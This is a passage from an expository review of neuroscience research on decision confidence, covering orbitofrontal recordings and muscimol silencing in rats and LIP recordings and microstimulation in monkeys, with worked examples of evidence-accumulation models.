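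The same neurons' activity predicted both how long the rat would wait on the current trial and how it would change its choice strategy on later trials. Confidence is useful for adjusting strategy because a rat learns more from a reward it was less sure of getting. In standard models of learning from reward, behaviour changes in proportion to the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. With a reward worth 1, a correct choice made with a confidence of 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4, and one made with a confidence of 0.95 leaves a gap of 0.05. The same drop of water should therefore affect the rat's later choices eight times as much in the first case.

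Masset and colleagues argue that a confidence signal can support metacognition only if it is abstract, meaning that it arises whatever the source of the information and guides more than one kind of behaviour. A signal that arose only with smells might be part of processing smells, and one that predicted only waiting might be part of preparing to leave the port. People can be unsure about a bus number, a sum or a name, and can respond by checking, waiting or asking someone else. The orbitofrontal signal shows a limited form of this flexibility, since it arises with two senses and has two behavioural uses.

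The evidence is strong that these are not sensory or motor neurons whose firing happens to correlate with accuracy. It is weaker that the signal concerns the rat's own decision, because an expectation of reward would be just as abstract. A rat can expect water after a sound or a smell, and that expectation should affect both how long it waits and what it learns.

### Confidence or expected reward

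Before 2008, neuroscientists mostly associated the orbitofrontal cortex with reward. Mainen and Kepecs describe an experiment in which monkeys chose between different amounts of different juices. Some neurons' firing followed how much the monkey valued the juice, as inferred from its preferences, regardless of the movement it used to choose. Steiner and Redish (2012) found in *The Road Not Taken* that activity representing reward in rats increased just after a hesitating animal turned towards one of its options. If the rat then arrived and found nothing, the activity shifted to represent the place where the reward would have been. Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco (2010), in *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain*, used the orbitofrontal cortex as a comparison area, on the grounds that it represents reward value on a continuous scale but plays no part in the choice.

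On this evidence, the neurons in the odour task may encode expected reward, with confidence as one input. Mainen said in the 2008 announcement that they seemed to register how uncertain the rat was about getting its reward. He and Kepecs later wrote that the brain can predict an outcome by averaging the outcomes of past trials or by assessing the quality of the evidence behind the current decision. They regarded the confidence signal as an example of the second method and left open whether the same neurons also respond to other components of value.

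The odour task can't distinguish confidence from expected reward. Every correct choice earned the same reward, so a rat with a confidence of 0.8 should expect 0.8 of a drop, and a neuron that multiplied confidence by reward size would fire exactly like one that encoded confidence alone. In Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019), Kepecs asks, "How do I really know that this is confidence or this is value?" To answer this, he used a mathematical model to derive how a confidence signal should vary with the difficulty of the decision and the choice made. These predictions distinguish confidence from the stimulus and from past rewards, but if the reward is fixed, they also hold for expected reward.

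A third possibility is that uncertainty neurons represent the variance of an outcome, often called risk. Mainen and Kepecs cite evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex represents this variance as well as the outcome's average. For a reward of one drop, the variance is C(1 − C), where C is confidence. It falls from 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 to 0.19 at 0.75 and 0.09 at 0.9. A neuron that fired more for riskier outcomes would therefore also fire more when confidence was lower.

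Changing the size of the reward while keeping confidence the same would help separate these interpretations. If the reward doubled, a neuron encoding only confidence should not change its firing. A neuron whose firing rises with expected reward should fire more, and so should one whose firing rises with risk, because doubling the reward quadruples its variance. An apparent uncertainty neuron that encoded low expected reward should fire less.

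Costa tried a behavioural version of this test. In blocks of trials, a correct choice on one side earned more water than on the other. The rats chose the richer side more often, but they waited equally long on both. This seems to count against the idea that waits depend on expected reward, because in the waiting model described earlier, doubling the reward on one side would make the best wait there about 1.2 seconds longer at the same confidence.

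But confidence was probably not the same on both sides. A rat drawn to the richer side will go there on weaker evidence, and Costa found that choices of the poorer side were more accurate. Lower confidence on the richer side could have shortened the waits there by as much as the larger reward lengthened them. Costa also explains the equal waits by opposing influences, a confidence estimate biased by reward and an unbiased one. Reward size may therefore still have affected the waits, and their equality doesn't show how the neurons would respond to reward size.

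Other recordings give mixed evidence on whether orbitofrontal neurons combine the components of value. According to Mainen and Kepecs, one group found neurons in rats whose firing varied with the delay before a reward or its size, but not both. In monkeys, another group found neurons that responded to one, two or all three of a reward's amount, cost and probability. If the rat result holds generally, a neuron that responded only to the probability of reward would not be surprising. In the odour task, that probability is decision confidence, so a neuron that tracks confidence could be part of a system for predicting reward.

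The idea that these neurons encode expected reward fits the data at least as well as the view that they encode confidence for its own sake. Even if they encode expected reward, they still carry information about how likely the rat's own choice is to be correct, because the rat's brain needs that information to predict reward in this task. It is uncertain whether any of the neurons would carry it in the same form if the rat had nothing to gain.

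### Newer work on uncertainty in the same area

Some recent studies concern kinds of uncertainty that are easily confused with decision confidence. AZoLifeSciences' *Rat Study Reveals Orbitofrontal Cortex Cells That Power Learning Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes research at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which rats chose between two options and the better one kept changing. Groups of orbitofrontal neurons became more engaged as the task became more uncertain. These rats were unsure which option was better, which they could learn only over many trials, whereas a rat in the odour task knows the rule but is unsure whether it has applied it correctly on the current trial.

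In research covered by Neuroscience News' *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed*, rats decided how long to wait for water by inferring a hidden state of the task. The researchers recorded more than 10,000 neurons and concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex is directly involved in these inferences. This makes it harder to identify confidence neurons from waiting time, because a neuron whose firing predicts waiting time may carry information about how plentiful water is elsewhere, which also affects the best wait. To count as a confidence neuron, it should also fire differently after correct and wrong choices about the same stimulus.

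Researchers are also trying to find out which cells carry the signal. In *Optotagging-Based Identification of Confidence Networks in the Orbitofrontal Cortex of Rats*, Murphy (2025) made cells of a chosen type sensitive to light in order to recognise them during recordings by their response to a flash.

### Source and influence of the signal

Even a neuron that tracked confidence perfectly might have received the signal from elsewhere. Costa describes recordings in which orbitofrontal neurons carried information about the odour before the decision but none about the coming choice. In other experiments, researchers made rats stay longer in the central port and recorded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct movements. The firing of neurons there often predicted the choice well before the rat moved, and it varied with both the difficulty of the mixture and whether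 the choice would be correct. Much of the information needed for confidence may therefore be available outside the orbitofrontal cortex before the rat reaches the port. The orbitofrontal cortex could compute confidence from this information or receive the finished estimate, and its neurons might fire in the same way in both cases.

Recordings also can't show whether the rat's waiting time depends on this firing. If another area computed confidence and sent it both to the orbitofrontal cortex and to the circuits that control leaving, orbitofrontal activity would predict waiting time trial by trial, as Masset and colleagues found, but waiting time would still track confidence without the orbitofrontal cortex. If the orbitofrontal cortex instead passed the signal on to those circuits, the recordings could look the same, but silencing the area would make waiting time track confidence less well.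 Lak and colleagues could test which was true because they silenced the area with muscimol while the rats were betting.

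## Recordings and electrical stimulation in monkeys

Orbitofrontal neurons in rats carry no information about a choice before the rat makes it, so their confidence signal may originate wherever the brain makes the decision. This is easier to test in monkeys, because neuroscientists have identified neurons whose activity tracks a decision about moving dots as it forms. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, recorded from such neurons and found that they also carried information about confidence.

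### Neurons that carry both choice and confidence

Kiani and Shadlen trained two monkeys on the sure-target task described earlier. The dots moved for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds. On some trials, the sure target appeared at least half a second after the dots vanished. Choosing it earned the monkey about 80% of the reward for a correct answer. Like the earlier monkeys, these two chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief, and were more accurate when they declined it than when it wasn't offered. This improvement appeared at almost every strength and duration of motion.

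In many sessions, the researchers also replayed the same sequence of dots repeatedly. The monkeys were still more accurate when they declined the sure target, so their bets must have depended partly on something that varied inside the monkeys, such as noise in their visual systems.

The researchers recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex with neurons that fire when a monkey plans an eye movement. They put one direction target inside the neuron's response field, the part of the visual field it responds to, and the other on the opposite side of the screen. While the monkey watched the dots, the neuron's firing rose before the monkey chose the target in the response field and fell before it chose the other. If the monkey later took the sure target, firing stayed between these two levels. This difference was present before the sure target appeared,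 when the monkey couldn't know whether it would be offered.

An intermediate average firing rate on sure-target trials could also come from a mixture of trials on which the monkey was committed to one choice and trials on which it was committed to the other. Suppose a neuron fires at about 40 spikes per second before one choice and 20 before the other, with a standard deviation of 5 in each case. If the monkey were committed to each side on half of its sure-target trials, the average would be 30 and the variance would be 25 + 100 = 125. If the neuron instead fired at about 30 on every trial, with the same standard deviation, the variance would be only 25. Kiani and Shadlen found that the variance on sure-target trials was significantly smaller than a mixture would produce. The monkey may still have been committed on some of these trials, but a mixture of committed states can't explain all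 of them.

The bets also varied with chance fluctuations in the firing. The further a neuron's firing was from the intermediate level on a given trial, the less likely the monkey was to take the sure target. This held after the researchers subtracted the average response to each strength and direction of motion, and also for identical sequences of dots. The effect of any one neuron was small, as expected if a large population governs the bet.

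Another possibility is that the monkey treated the task as a choice among three targets and sometimes began planning an eye movement to the sure target before it appeared. The monkey could have done this because the sure target's location was the same throughout the experiment. To check, the researchers recorded 19 neurons with that location in their response fields. Before the sure target appeared, these neurons fired weakly, and their firing didn't predict whether the monkey would choose it. This also counts against the idea that the monkey was shifting its attention to that location when unsure.

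As with the rat neurons, confidence is hard to distinguish from expected reward. Kiani and Shadlen argue that expected reward fits less well, because a monkey should expect more reward when the motion is stronger, yet on trials where the monkey declined the sure target, firing just before the target appeared hardly varied with motion strength. But confidence should also be higher for stronger motion on those trials, so the firing rate at that moment can't be a complete measure of confidence either. In Kiani and Shadlen's model, confidence also depends on how long the evidence took to build up.

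### How accumulated evidence gives the odds of being right

The model is called bounded evidence accumulation. At each moment, the dots provide a small, noisy piece of evidence for left or right, and the brain adds it to a running total, *v*. The total starts at zero and drifts upwards for rightward motion and downwards for leftward motion. It drifts faster when the motion is stronger, and noise makes it wander. The decision ends when *v* reaches an upper or lower bound, or when the dots disappear. The monkey then chooses right if *v* is positive and left if it is negative.

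The average firing of LIP neurons ramps up or down much as *v* does. Averaging over many trials hides the wandering, but *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* has since found it on single trials by recording from many LIP neurons at once.

Confidence is the probability that the sign of *v* is correct. Suppose first that the motion has only one possible strength, so that *v* drifts at a known rate μ, and that the variance of the noise grows by 1 each second. Bayes' rule then gives a simple result for the natural logarithm of the odds that the motion is to the right:

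ln odds = 2μ*v*

Time doesn't appear in this formula, so a given total is equally good evidence whether it took a long or a short time to reach. In the experiment, however, the strength of the motion varied unpredictably from trial to trial. The same total is more convincing if the motion is strong, and the time it took to reach provides a clue to the strength. Bayes' rule now gives

ln odds = ln [ Σ p(μ) e^(μ*v* − μ²*t*/2) / Σ p(μ) e^(−μ*v* − μ²*t*/2) ]

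where *t* is the elapsed time, p(μ) is how common each strength is, and the sums run over all the strengths.

Suppose there are two equally common strengths, with drift rates of 0.5 and 3 per second, and the total has reached 0.8. A monkey that knew the motion was strong could be 99% sure of having chosen correctly, and one that knew it was weak could be 69% sure. A monkey that doesn't know the strength has to infer it from the time:

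| Time taken to reach a total of 0.8 | Probability that the motion is strong | Probability that "right" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 68% | 90% |
| 0.4 s | 47% | 83% |
| 0.8 s | 13% | 73% |

If the sure target gives 80% of the full reward and errors carry no extra penalty, the monkey should gamble in the first two cases and take the sure target in the third. Its choice of direction would be the same in all three.

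Kiani and Shadlen's version has three adjustable parameters: how strongly the motion drives *v*, the height of the bounds, and the odds below which the monkey takes the sure target. They set these using how often the monkeys chose the sure target and how accurate they were when there wasn't one. The model then predicted the monkeys' accuracy when they declined the sure target, and it accounted for 95% of the variation in the grouped data. This is a good test because they hadn't used those accuracies to set the parameters.

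### Decision time as a clue

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, tested how decision time relates to confidence in people. Six participants watched moving dots and, when they were ready, answered with a single eye movement to one of two bars. The bar they chose showed which direction they judged the motion to be, and where their gaze landed along the bar showed how confident they were. Participants were less confident when they answered more slowly, even for motion of the same strength.

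Slower answers might simply be those based on worse evidence. To separate time from accuracy, the researchers interrupted some of the weakest displays with a 160-millisecond pulse that played the preceding frames in reverse. This roughly cancelled the evidence the participant had just seen, so the decision had to continue from an earlier point. The pulse lengthened the five participants' responses by 223 milliseconds on average and lowered their confidence. Accuracy didn't change detectably, although the pooled data could have revealed a change of about 4.5 percentage points. Reversing the dots can't cancel noise that has already built up in the brain. Still, in four of the five participants, confidence fell by more than the small differences in accuracy would predict.

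In these experiments, confidence also varied with the strength of the motion when response time was the same. A single running total can't explain this. If the participant answers when the total reaches a bound, the total is the same at the end of every decision for a given choice, so only time can distinguish a confident answer from an unsure one. Kiani and colleagues therefore used a race model, with a separate total for each direction. The further behind the losing total is when the other one reaches its bound, the more likely the choice is to be correct, so the brain can estimate confidence from the losing total and the elapsed time.

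### Stimulating the visual cortex

Recordings can't establish that the evidence behind the choice also determines the bet. In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) therefore altered the evidence. They worked in two neighbouring areas of the visual cortex, the middle temporal area (MT) and the medial superior temporal area (MST), where many neurons respond best to motion in a particular direction. Neurons with similar preferences lie close together, so a weak current at one site mostly excites neurons that prefer the same direction. Earlier experiments had shown that such a current makes monkeys choose that direction more often.

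The researchers stimulated 63 sites in two monkeys with currents of 5 to 10 microamps, on a random half of trials in the sure-target task. The actual motion still determined which answer earned a reward. The monkeys took the sure target about equally often with and without stimulation, and if anything slightly less often with it. The researchers had considered it possible that the artificial activity would seem odd to the monkeys, which might have led them to take the sure target more often.

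Stimulation changed when the monkeys took the sure target. Normally, they take it most often when the motion is weakest, because the evidence for left and right is then about equal. In the model that fitted the data, the current's average effect was about the same as making an extra 11% of the dots drift in the direction the stimulated neurons prefer. If those neurons prefer rightward motion and 12.8% of the dots drift to the left, the monkey has evidence equivalent to less than 2% drifting left, so it is close to guessing and should often take the sure target. If 12.8% drift to the right, the evidence is equivalent to about 24% drifting right, and the monkey should be more willing to choose a direction instead of the sure target. With no net motion, it should often choose right with some confidence. Both the choices of direction and the use of the sure target shifted in this way. Across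 the 63 sites, the sizes of the two shifts had a correlation of 0.87.

One decision variable predicts both shifts because the sign of the accumulated evidence gives the choice, and its size and the elapsed time give the odds of being correct. Fetsch and colleagues tested this by estimating the current's effect on the evidence from the sure-target choices alone. With this estimate, their model successfully predicted the direction choices on stimulated trials. They assumed that the current didn't change how the brain converted evidence into confidence or how much confidence the monkeys required before gambling. Letting this requirement change didn't improve the fit to the main data enough to justify the extra parameter.

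On stimulated trials, the monkeys were still more accurate when they declined the sure target than when it wasn't offered. This suggests that the current changed the evidence rather than forcing rightward choices on some trials regardless of it, and that the monkeys judged the quality of the changed evidence as they normally did.

Two control experiments support this interpretation. In one, the researchers replaced the current with a real change in the dots' motion, and choices and bets again shifted together. In the other, they used a current ten times stronger than usual at eight sites in one monkey. A strong current spreads to neurons with many preferred directions, which weakens the signal about direction. The monkey became less accurate and took the sure target on 49% of trials instead of 45%, which shows that it could report lower confidence when the stimulation made the evidence worse.

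Unlike a change in the dots, the weak current also made the monkeys take the sure target slightly less often than normal when the evidence was most evenly balanced. Fetsch and colleagues attribute this to extra noise, which makes *v* wander further from zero. If the brain interprets *v* in the usual way, it will mistake some of this wandering for evidence, and the monkey will become more confident although it has learned nothing about the motion.

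Other researchers silenced MT neurons with light in the same task. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that this biased both choices and confidence, but only briefly. The effect on both again suggests that the choice and the bet depend on the same visual evidence, and its short duration suggests that the brain can compensate for some disturbances.

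### A choice and a bet in one eye movement

In the sure-target task, the monkey doesn't report a left or right choice on the trials when its confidence is lowest. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch, in *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, avoided this by giving two monkeys four targets, a high bet and a low bet for each direction, left and right. The monkey looked at one target whenever it was ready. A high bet earned more juice than a low bet if correct, but led to a delay of 2 to 3 seconds if wrong. A wrong low bet had no penalty.

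The monkeys were more accurate when they bet high, even with identical sequences of dots. They still made decisions when they bet low, since they were accurate on those trials and did better when the motion was stronger. They also bet high less often when they took longer to respond, for almost every strength of motion, which extends the finding about decision time from people to monkeys.

This design let the researchers compare two accounts of when confidence arises. In a serial model, the brain first settles on a direction and then gathers more evidence to decide how much to bet. In a parallel model, it uses the same stretch of evidence for both at once, in a race between two totals like the one described above. The parallel model fitted both monkeys better. When the monkeys chose the wrong direction, they bet high more often if the motion was strong. The serial model predicted that they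 would do so less often, because the extra evidence would reveal the mistake.

The rats showed the opposite pattern, waiting the least time after errors with easy odours. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch attribute the difference to timing. A rat that waits after its choice can reconsider the evidence, but a monkey that chooses and bets at the same time can't. The monkeys could also use their decision time as a cue to difficulty, and Rausch and Zehetleitner's simulations showed that a reliable cue to difficulty can make confidence in errors higher on easier trials. The two species may therefore assess confidence in similar ways despite the different patterns.

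Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch recorded 407 LIP neurons during the task. About 200 milliseconds after the dots started moving, the neurons' combined activity began to predict both the direction and the bet. If the brain had settled on a direction first, the bet should have become predictable later. The researchers made these predictions with statistical decoders, which weight each neuron's firing to predict as accurately as possible. When the direction decoder gave a more certain prediction, the bet decoder was more likely to predict a high bet. During deliberation, this relationship was strongest when both decoders used activity from the same moment. In the published version of the study (2025), the researchers conclude that the brain can process a single stream of evidence for both the direction and the bet at the same time.

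The two signals differed, however. Prediction of the direction peaked just before the eye movement, while prediction of the bet peaked about a tenth of a second after it began. The neurons that mattered most for predicting one also tended to matter for predicting the other, but the correlation was only about 0.2. The researchers found no sign of separate groups of neurons for choices and bets. Individual neurons seemed to contribute to both in varying proportions.

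### The same neurons can carry different signals

Even if the same neurons carry both choice and confidence, the brain may have to combine their activity differently to extract each. The made-up firing rates below, in spikes per second, show how this could work with two neurons.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses left quickly, strong motion | 38 | 22 | 60 | 16 |
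| Chooses left slowly, weak motion | 28 | 32 | 60 | −4 |
| Chooses right | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0 |

The sum gives the choice but can't separate the confident choice of left from the unsure one. The difference separates them easily.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found something similar in LIP. They reanalysed recordings from two monkeys, with 54 to 203 neurons recorded at once, and used the activity just before an eye movement to predict whether the choice would be correct. They focused on neurons whose response fields covered one of the two direction targets. On average, these neurons reach about the same firing rate just before the monkey chooses that target, regardless of motion strength. This is expected when a total reaches its bound, and it would seem to leave no information about confidence.

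The average hid differences between neurons. Some fired more when the motion had been stronger, and others when the decision had taken longer. Zylberberg and Shadlen weighted neurons according to these differences and could then distinguish correct from wrong choices with an AUROC of 0.72. This AUROC is calculated like the type-2 AUROC of a bet, but from neural activity instead of behaviour. The weighting that best predicted the choice itself gave an AUROC of only 0.57 for accuracy, not far above the chance level of 0.5. In a space with one dimension per neuron, the best directions for reading out choice and accuracy were about 76 degrees apart on average.

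The finding also challenges the race model, in which confidence depends mostly on the losing total because the winning total always ends at its bound. But the neurons carried more information about accuracy when the monkey chose the target in their response fields, and so when they represented the winner. The brain might therefore estimate confidence fairly directly from the winning neurons, without a separate record of the losing total or the decision time.

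It isn't known whether the monkeys used this information. The experiment gave them no way to report confidence, so Zylberberg and Shadlen could only show that their neural estimate varied with motion strength, response time and accuracy in the same way as confidence reports from people in an earlier experiment. They acknowledge that the estimate might also reflect expected reward.

### Signals in the frontal cortex and superior colliculus

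Outside LIP, some recordings suggest more of a division between decision and confidence. *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes a task that Middlebrooks and Sommer (2012) used with monkeys. The monkey saw a visual cue and then looked at the target where the cue had been. Next, it bet on its answer by looking at a high-bet or low-bet target. A high bet brought the largest reward if the answer was correct, but no reward and a 5-second timeout if it was wrong. A low bet brought a small reward either way.

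The researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex and from two frontal areas involved in eye movements, the frontal eye field and the supplementary eye field. All three contained neurons with activity related to the decision and to the bet. Only the supplementary eye field had activity that linked a decision to the appropriate bet. This activity started during the decision and continued until the monkey bet.

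The link matters because a neuron related only to the bet might just help plan the second eye movement. Activity that starts with the decision and continues until the bet could carry information about the decision's accuracy to the bet. The supplementary eye field is therefore a good candidate for a separate stage that uses information about the decision. The result is weaker evidence that the other areas lack this information, because a recording can miss it if only a few neurons carry it or if it appears only in the combined activity of multiple neurons. Zylberberg and Shadlen cite work by Fan and colleagues, who found signals of both accuracy and expected reward in the frontal eye field in a different task.

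Confidence and accuracy usually rise and fall together, so a neural signal that follows one will tend to follow the other. To separate them, Odegaard and colleagues (2018) used motion displays that monkeys judged equally accurately but with different levels of confidence. They recorded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps direct eye movements, and a decoder predicted the monkeys' choices from this activity about equally well at both confidence levels. They concluded that the colliculus probably signals how likely a decision is to be correct but isn't critical to the confidence that monkeys report.

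This conclusion depends on what the decoder was trained to predict. In LIP, the combination of neurons that best predicts the choice provides little information about whether that choice is correct. A decoder trained to predict choices from activity in the colliculus could likewise have missed a confidence signal carried by another combination of the same neurons.

Confidence can depart from accuracy because people give more weight to evidence for their choice than to evidence against it when judging confidence. Adding dots that move in both directions can therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* models how one brain area could produce this effect. In the model, neurons that accumulate evidence for one direction differ in how strongly evidence for the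 other direction inhibits them. The strongly inhibited neurons determine the choice, and the weakly inhibited ones determine confidence. Recordings from the superior colliculus gave preliminary support to the prediction that its evidence-accumulating neurons differ in this way. If the model is right, different neurons in the same area use the same evidence to produce choice and confidence.

### Why a shared signal leaves room for a later stage

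Kiani and Shadlen argue that their results remove the need for a metacognitive explanation of how monkeys monitor their certainty. The case is strong that the choice and the bet draw on the same accumulated evidence, at least in these tasks. But the brain still has to turn that evidence into a bet, and a separate circuit could do that.

The accumulation model includes such a step. The brain needs only the sign of *v* to choose a direction, but to bet well it also has to combine the size of *v* with elapsed time, convert the result into odds, and compare those odds with the reward from the sure target. LIP neurons might do all of this, or another area might receive their signals and do part of it. Kiani and Shadlen think LIP probably passes the computation of certainty on to areas that anticipate reward, which could include the orbitofrontal cortex.

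Stimulating the visual cortex can't show where this step happens, because the current changes the evidence before it reaches either the decision circuit or any later circuit that judges the decision. If a later circuit uses that evidence to estimate whether the choice is correct, a current that adds false evidence for rightward motion will shift the bets along with the choices, as Fetsch and colleagues found. Their results do count against a confidence system that relies on a different source of evidence or that can detect and correct for the artificial activity.

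Fleming and Daw point out that passing a decision variable from one brain area to another may be enough to separate confidence from the decision. The signal can pick up noise on the way, leaving the second area with a slightly different value from the one that determined the choice. This fits their second-order model, but the two values could be so highly correlated that they look like a single signal in most experiments.

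A later stage need not involve a separate process, though. In *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*, Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues compared models of confidence using behaviour and an independent neural marker of accumulation. They concluded that the process behind the choice also informs the later confidence report. If evidence keeps accumulating after the choice is fixed, confidence can still change, and the two would then dissociate without a second circuit.

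If a separate circuit does read the accumulated evidence, damage to it could affect bets in several ways. If the circuit no longer registered elapsed time, the monkey would treat the three cases in the table of decision times as equally safe gambles. If the circuit's estimates became noisier, the monkey's bets would be less closely related to its accuracy. Either change would lower metacognitive sensitivity. If the damage only raised the odds required for a gamble, the monkey would take the sure target more often, but its confidence estimates could be as good as before. None of these changes would affect the sign of *v*, so the monkey would still choose left and right as accurately as before.

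If the decision depends on LIP, silencing it should instead impair both choices and bets. LIP's role in the decision is disputed. Katz and colleagues (2016) saw no effect on behaviour when they inactivated the area, but Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch cite at least four other studies that support a causal role. If the decision doesn't depend on LIP, its neurons may only reflect a choice and confidence that other areas have produced.

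## Silencing brain areas in rats

The recordings in rats showed that orbitofrontal firing predicts how long a rat will wait for its water, but they couldn't show whether the wait depends on that firing. To test this, Lak and colleagues used muscimol to silence the orbitofrontal cortex in rats that had already learned the time wager.

### The same choices, less informative waits

The researchers implanted nine rats with cannulae, thin tubes that guide a drug into the brain. Each rat had four, two on each side, aimed at the lower outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex. On muscimol days, the researchers infused the drug under light anaesthesia and began testing about half an hour later. These days alternated with control days, on which the rats received either saline or no injection. Saline made no difference, so the researchers combined the data from both kinds of control day.

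Afterwards, they examined slices of each brain to see where the cannulae had ended up. Only four rats had at least three of their four cannulae on target. The main analysis covers these rats, which completed 24,032 control trials and 11,106 muscimol trials. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect.

| Measure | Effect across the four rats | Effect in individual rats |
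|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant change (*p* > 0.60) | No significant change in any rat |
| Time spent sniffing the odour | No significant change (*p* > 0.20) | Changed in two rats (*p* = 0.01) |
| Mean wait | No significant change (*p* > 0.80) | Changed in one rat (*p* = 0.01) |
| Dependence of waits on difficulty and outcome | Weaker (*p* < 0.01) | Weaker in all four (*p* < 0.01) |
| Rise in accuracy with longer waits | Flatter (*p* < 0.05) | Flatter in three (*p* < 0.05) |
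| Confidence-reporting index | Lower (*p* < 0.05) | Lower in all four (*p* < 0.01) |

Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex left the mean wait unchanged because the rats gave up sooner after correct choices and later after errors. On control days, they discriminated the odours better on trials with long waits than on trials with short ones, but this difference was negligible on muscimol days.

The confidence-reporting index is the type-2 AUROC, rescaled so that 0 means the waits carry no information about accuracy and 1 means they separate correct choices from errors perfectly. The researchers calculated it separately for each level of difficulty, so its fall means that the waits became worse at separating correct choices from errors on equally difficult mixtures.

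### Cannulae that missed their target

The five rats with misplaced cannulae served as a control. In three of them, the cannulae lay too far to the side. These rats had the same surgery, anaesthesia and drug as the others, but muscimol changed neither their accuracy nor the pattern of their waits. This makes it unlikely that the drug disrupted the other rats' waits by making them groggy, since grogginess should affect waiting wherever the drug went in.

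In the remaining two rats, some cannulae had reached the piriform cortex, which lies below the target and processes smells. Muscimol made both rats less accurate, so the drug could disrupt these well-practised decisions if it reached the right place.

The results from these two rats don't establish the other half of a double dissociation, with the piriform cortex needed for decisions and the orbitofrontal cortex for bets. The drug also reached the orbitofrontal cortex, so we can't tell what happens to the waits when only the piriform cortex is silent. Even an injection confined to the piriform cortex might not be enough, because the type-2 AUROC tends to fall with accuracy. The experimenter would also have to show that the waits still made the best of the rat's poorer evidence, perhaps by using the ratio meta-d′/d′.

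The standard objection to single dissociations therefore still applies in a narrower form. The orbitofrontal cortex might contribute slightly to both the choice and the wait, and silencing it might disrupt the wait more than the choice.

### Four rats and an unchanged accuracy

Only four rats were tested, although each completed thousands of trials. The tests within each rat leave little doubt that muscimol made that rat's waits less informative, but they are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in other rats. If the drug had no effect and the index was equally likely to rise or fall in each rat, it would fall in all four about one time in 16. The result across rats therefore depends on the four effects being large and similar, as well as in the same direction. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence* offers some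 support from people. Their metacognitive sensitivity fell, without a change in accuracy, when researchers passed a weak current through the scalp over this area.

The unchanged accuracy also doesn't rule out a real difference too small to reach significance. If the trials were split evenly among the rats, each completed about 2,800 with muscimol and 6,000 without. With accuracy around 73%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more allowing for differences between days. A loss of 5 points would probably have shown up in at least some of the rats, but a loss of 1 point could easily have gone unnoticed.

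But a small, unnoticed loss of accuracy wouldn't explain the change in the waits. In the odour model described earlier, a fall in accuracy from 71% to 69% on the 60:40 mixture would lower the type-2 AUROC only from 0.68 to 0.66. The decisions the rats followed with long waits would still be clearly more accurate than those they followed with short waits.

Accuracy may have stayed the same because other areas compensated for the silenced orbitofrontal cortex. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT* reports that when researchers silenced the motion-sensitive area MT in monkeys, the effects on choices and confidence soon faded. In the rats, muscimol had been acting for about half an hour before testing began, which may have given the rest of the brain time to adjust. So the orbitofrontal cortex may still play some part in the rats' choices when it is working, even though they could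 evidently choose without it.

The second is that the rats had practised the odour rule for weeks. In the University of California experiment covered by AZoLifeSciences, rats had to keep learning which of two options was better. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex made them less likely to choose the better option and less likely to repeat a choice that had just earned a reward. The area can therefore affect choices, at least while an animal is still learning what the options are worth.

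### Impatience, timing and reward

How long a rat waits depends not only on its confidence but also on how patient it is, how well it judges time and how much it expects from waiting in general. Muscimol could have affected any of these, but each effect would have changed the rats' waiting in a different way.

| Possible effect of muscimol | Waits after correct choices | Waits after errors |
|---|---|---|
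| The rat becomes impatient | Shorter | Shorter |
| The rat's sense of time runs fast or slow | All shorter or all longer | The same change |
| The rat's sense of time becomes erratic | More variable, same average | More variable, same average |
| The rat expects less reward in general | Shorter | Shorter |
| Confidence stops affecting the wait | Shorter | Longer |
| Observed | Shorter | Longer |

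Lak and colleagues use the longer waits after errors to argue against a general loss of motivation or reward expectation. They also take the steady mean wait as a sign that the rats could still judge elapsed time. The steady mean is good evidence that the rats' sense of time had not become fast or slow, but their timing could still have become erratic.

Suppose a rat waits 5 seconds on average after correct choices and 3 seconds after errors. If its waits vary with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, the type-2 AUROC is 0.87. If the drug doubles this variation, the AUROC falls to 0.72, although both averages and the rat's confidence are unchanged. A fall in the AUROC could therefore come from poor timing alone. In the experiment, the two averages also moved towards each other, which is better evidence of an effect on confidence because extra variability wouldn't cause it.

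The results are roughly what we would expect if the rats had started to treat every choice as equally likely to be correct. In the waiting model, with the values used earlier, a rat with a confidence of 0.6 should wait 2.7 seconds and one with a confidence of 0.9 should wait 5.4. If the two confidence levels are equally common, the mean wait is 4.0 seconds. A rat that gave every choice its average chance of success, 0.75, would wait 3.7 seconds each time. Its long waits would get shorter and its short waits longer, with little change in the mean.

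### The anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala

In a later experiment, silencing one area did make rats impatient. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* (Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues, 2019) compared the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, with the basolateral amygdala, a deeper region involved in learning what is rewarding or threatening.

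The rats looked at a striped patch partly hidden by visual noise. They touched one side of a screen if the stripes were horizontal and the other if they were vertical. Only 70% of correct choices earned a sugar pellet, which came after a delay averaging 8 seconds. A rat could stop waiting and start a new trial any time from 2 seconds after its choice. The stripes had three strengths relative to the noise, and accuracy rose from 69% at the weakest to 80% at the strongest. Without silencing, the rats waited 4.7 seconds longer after correct choices than after errors.

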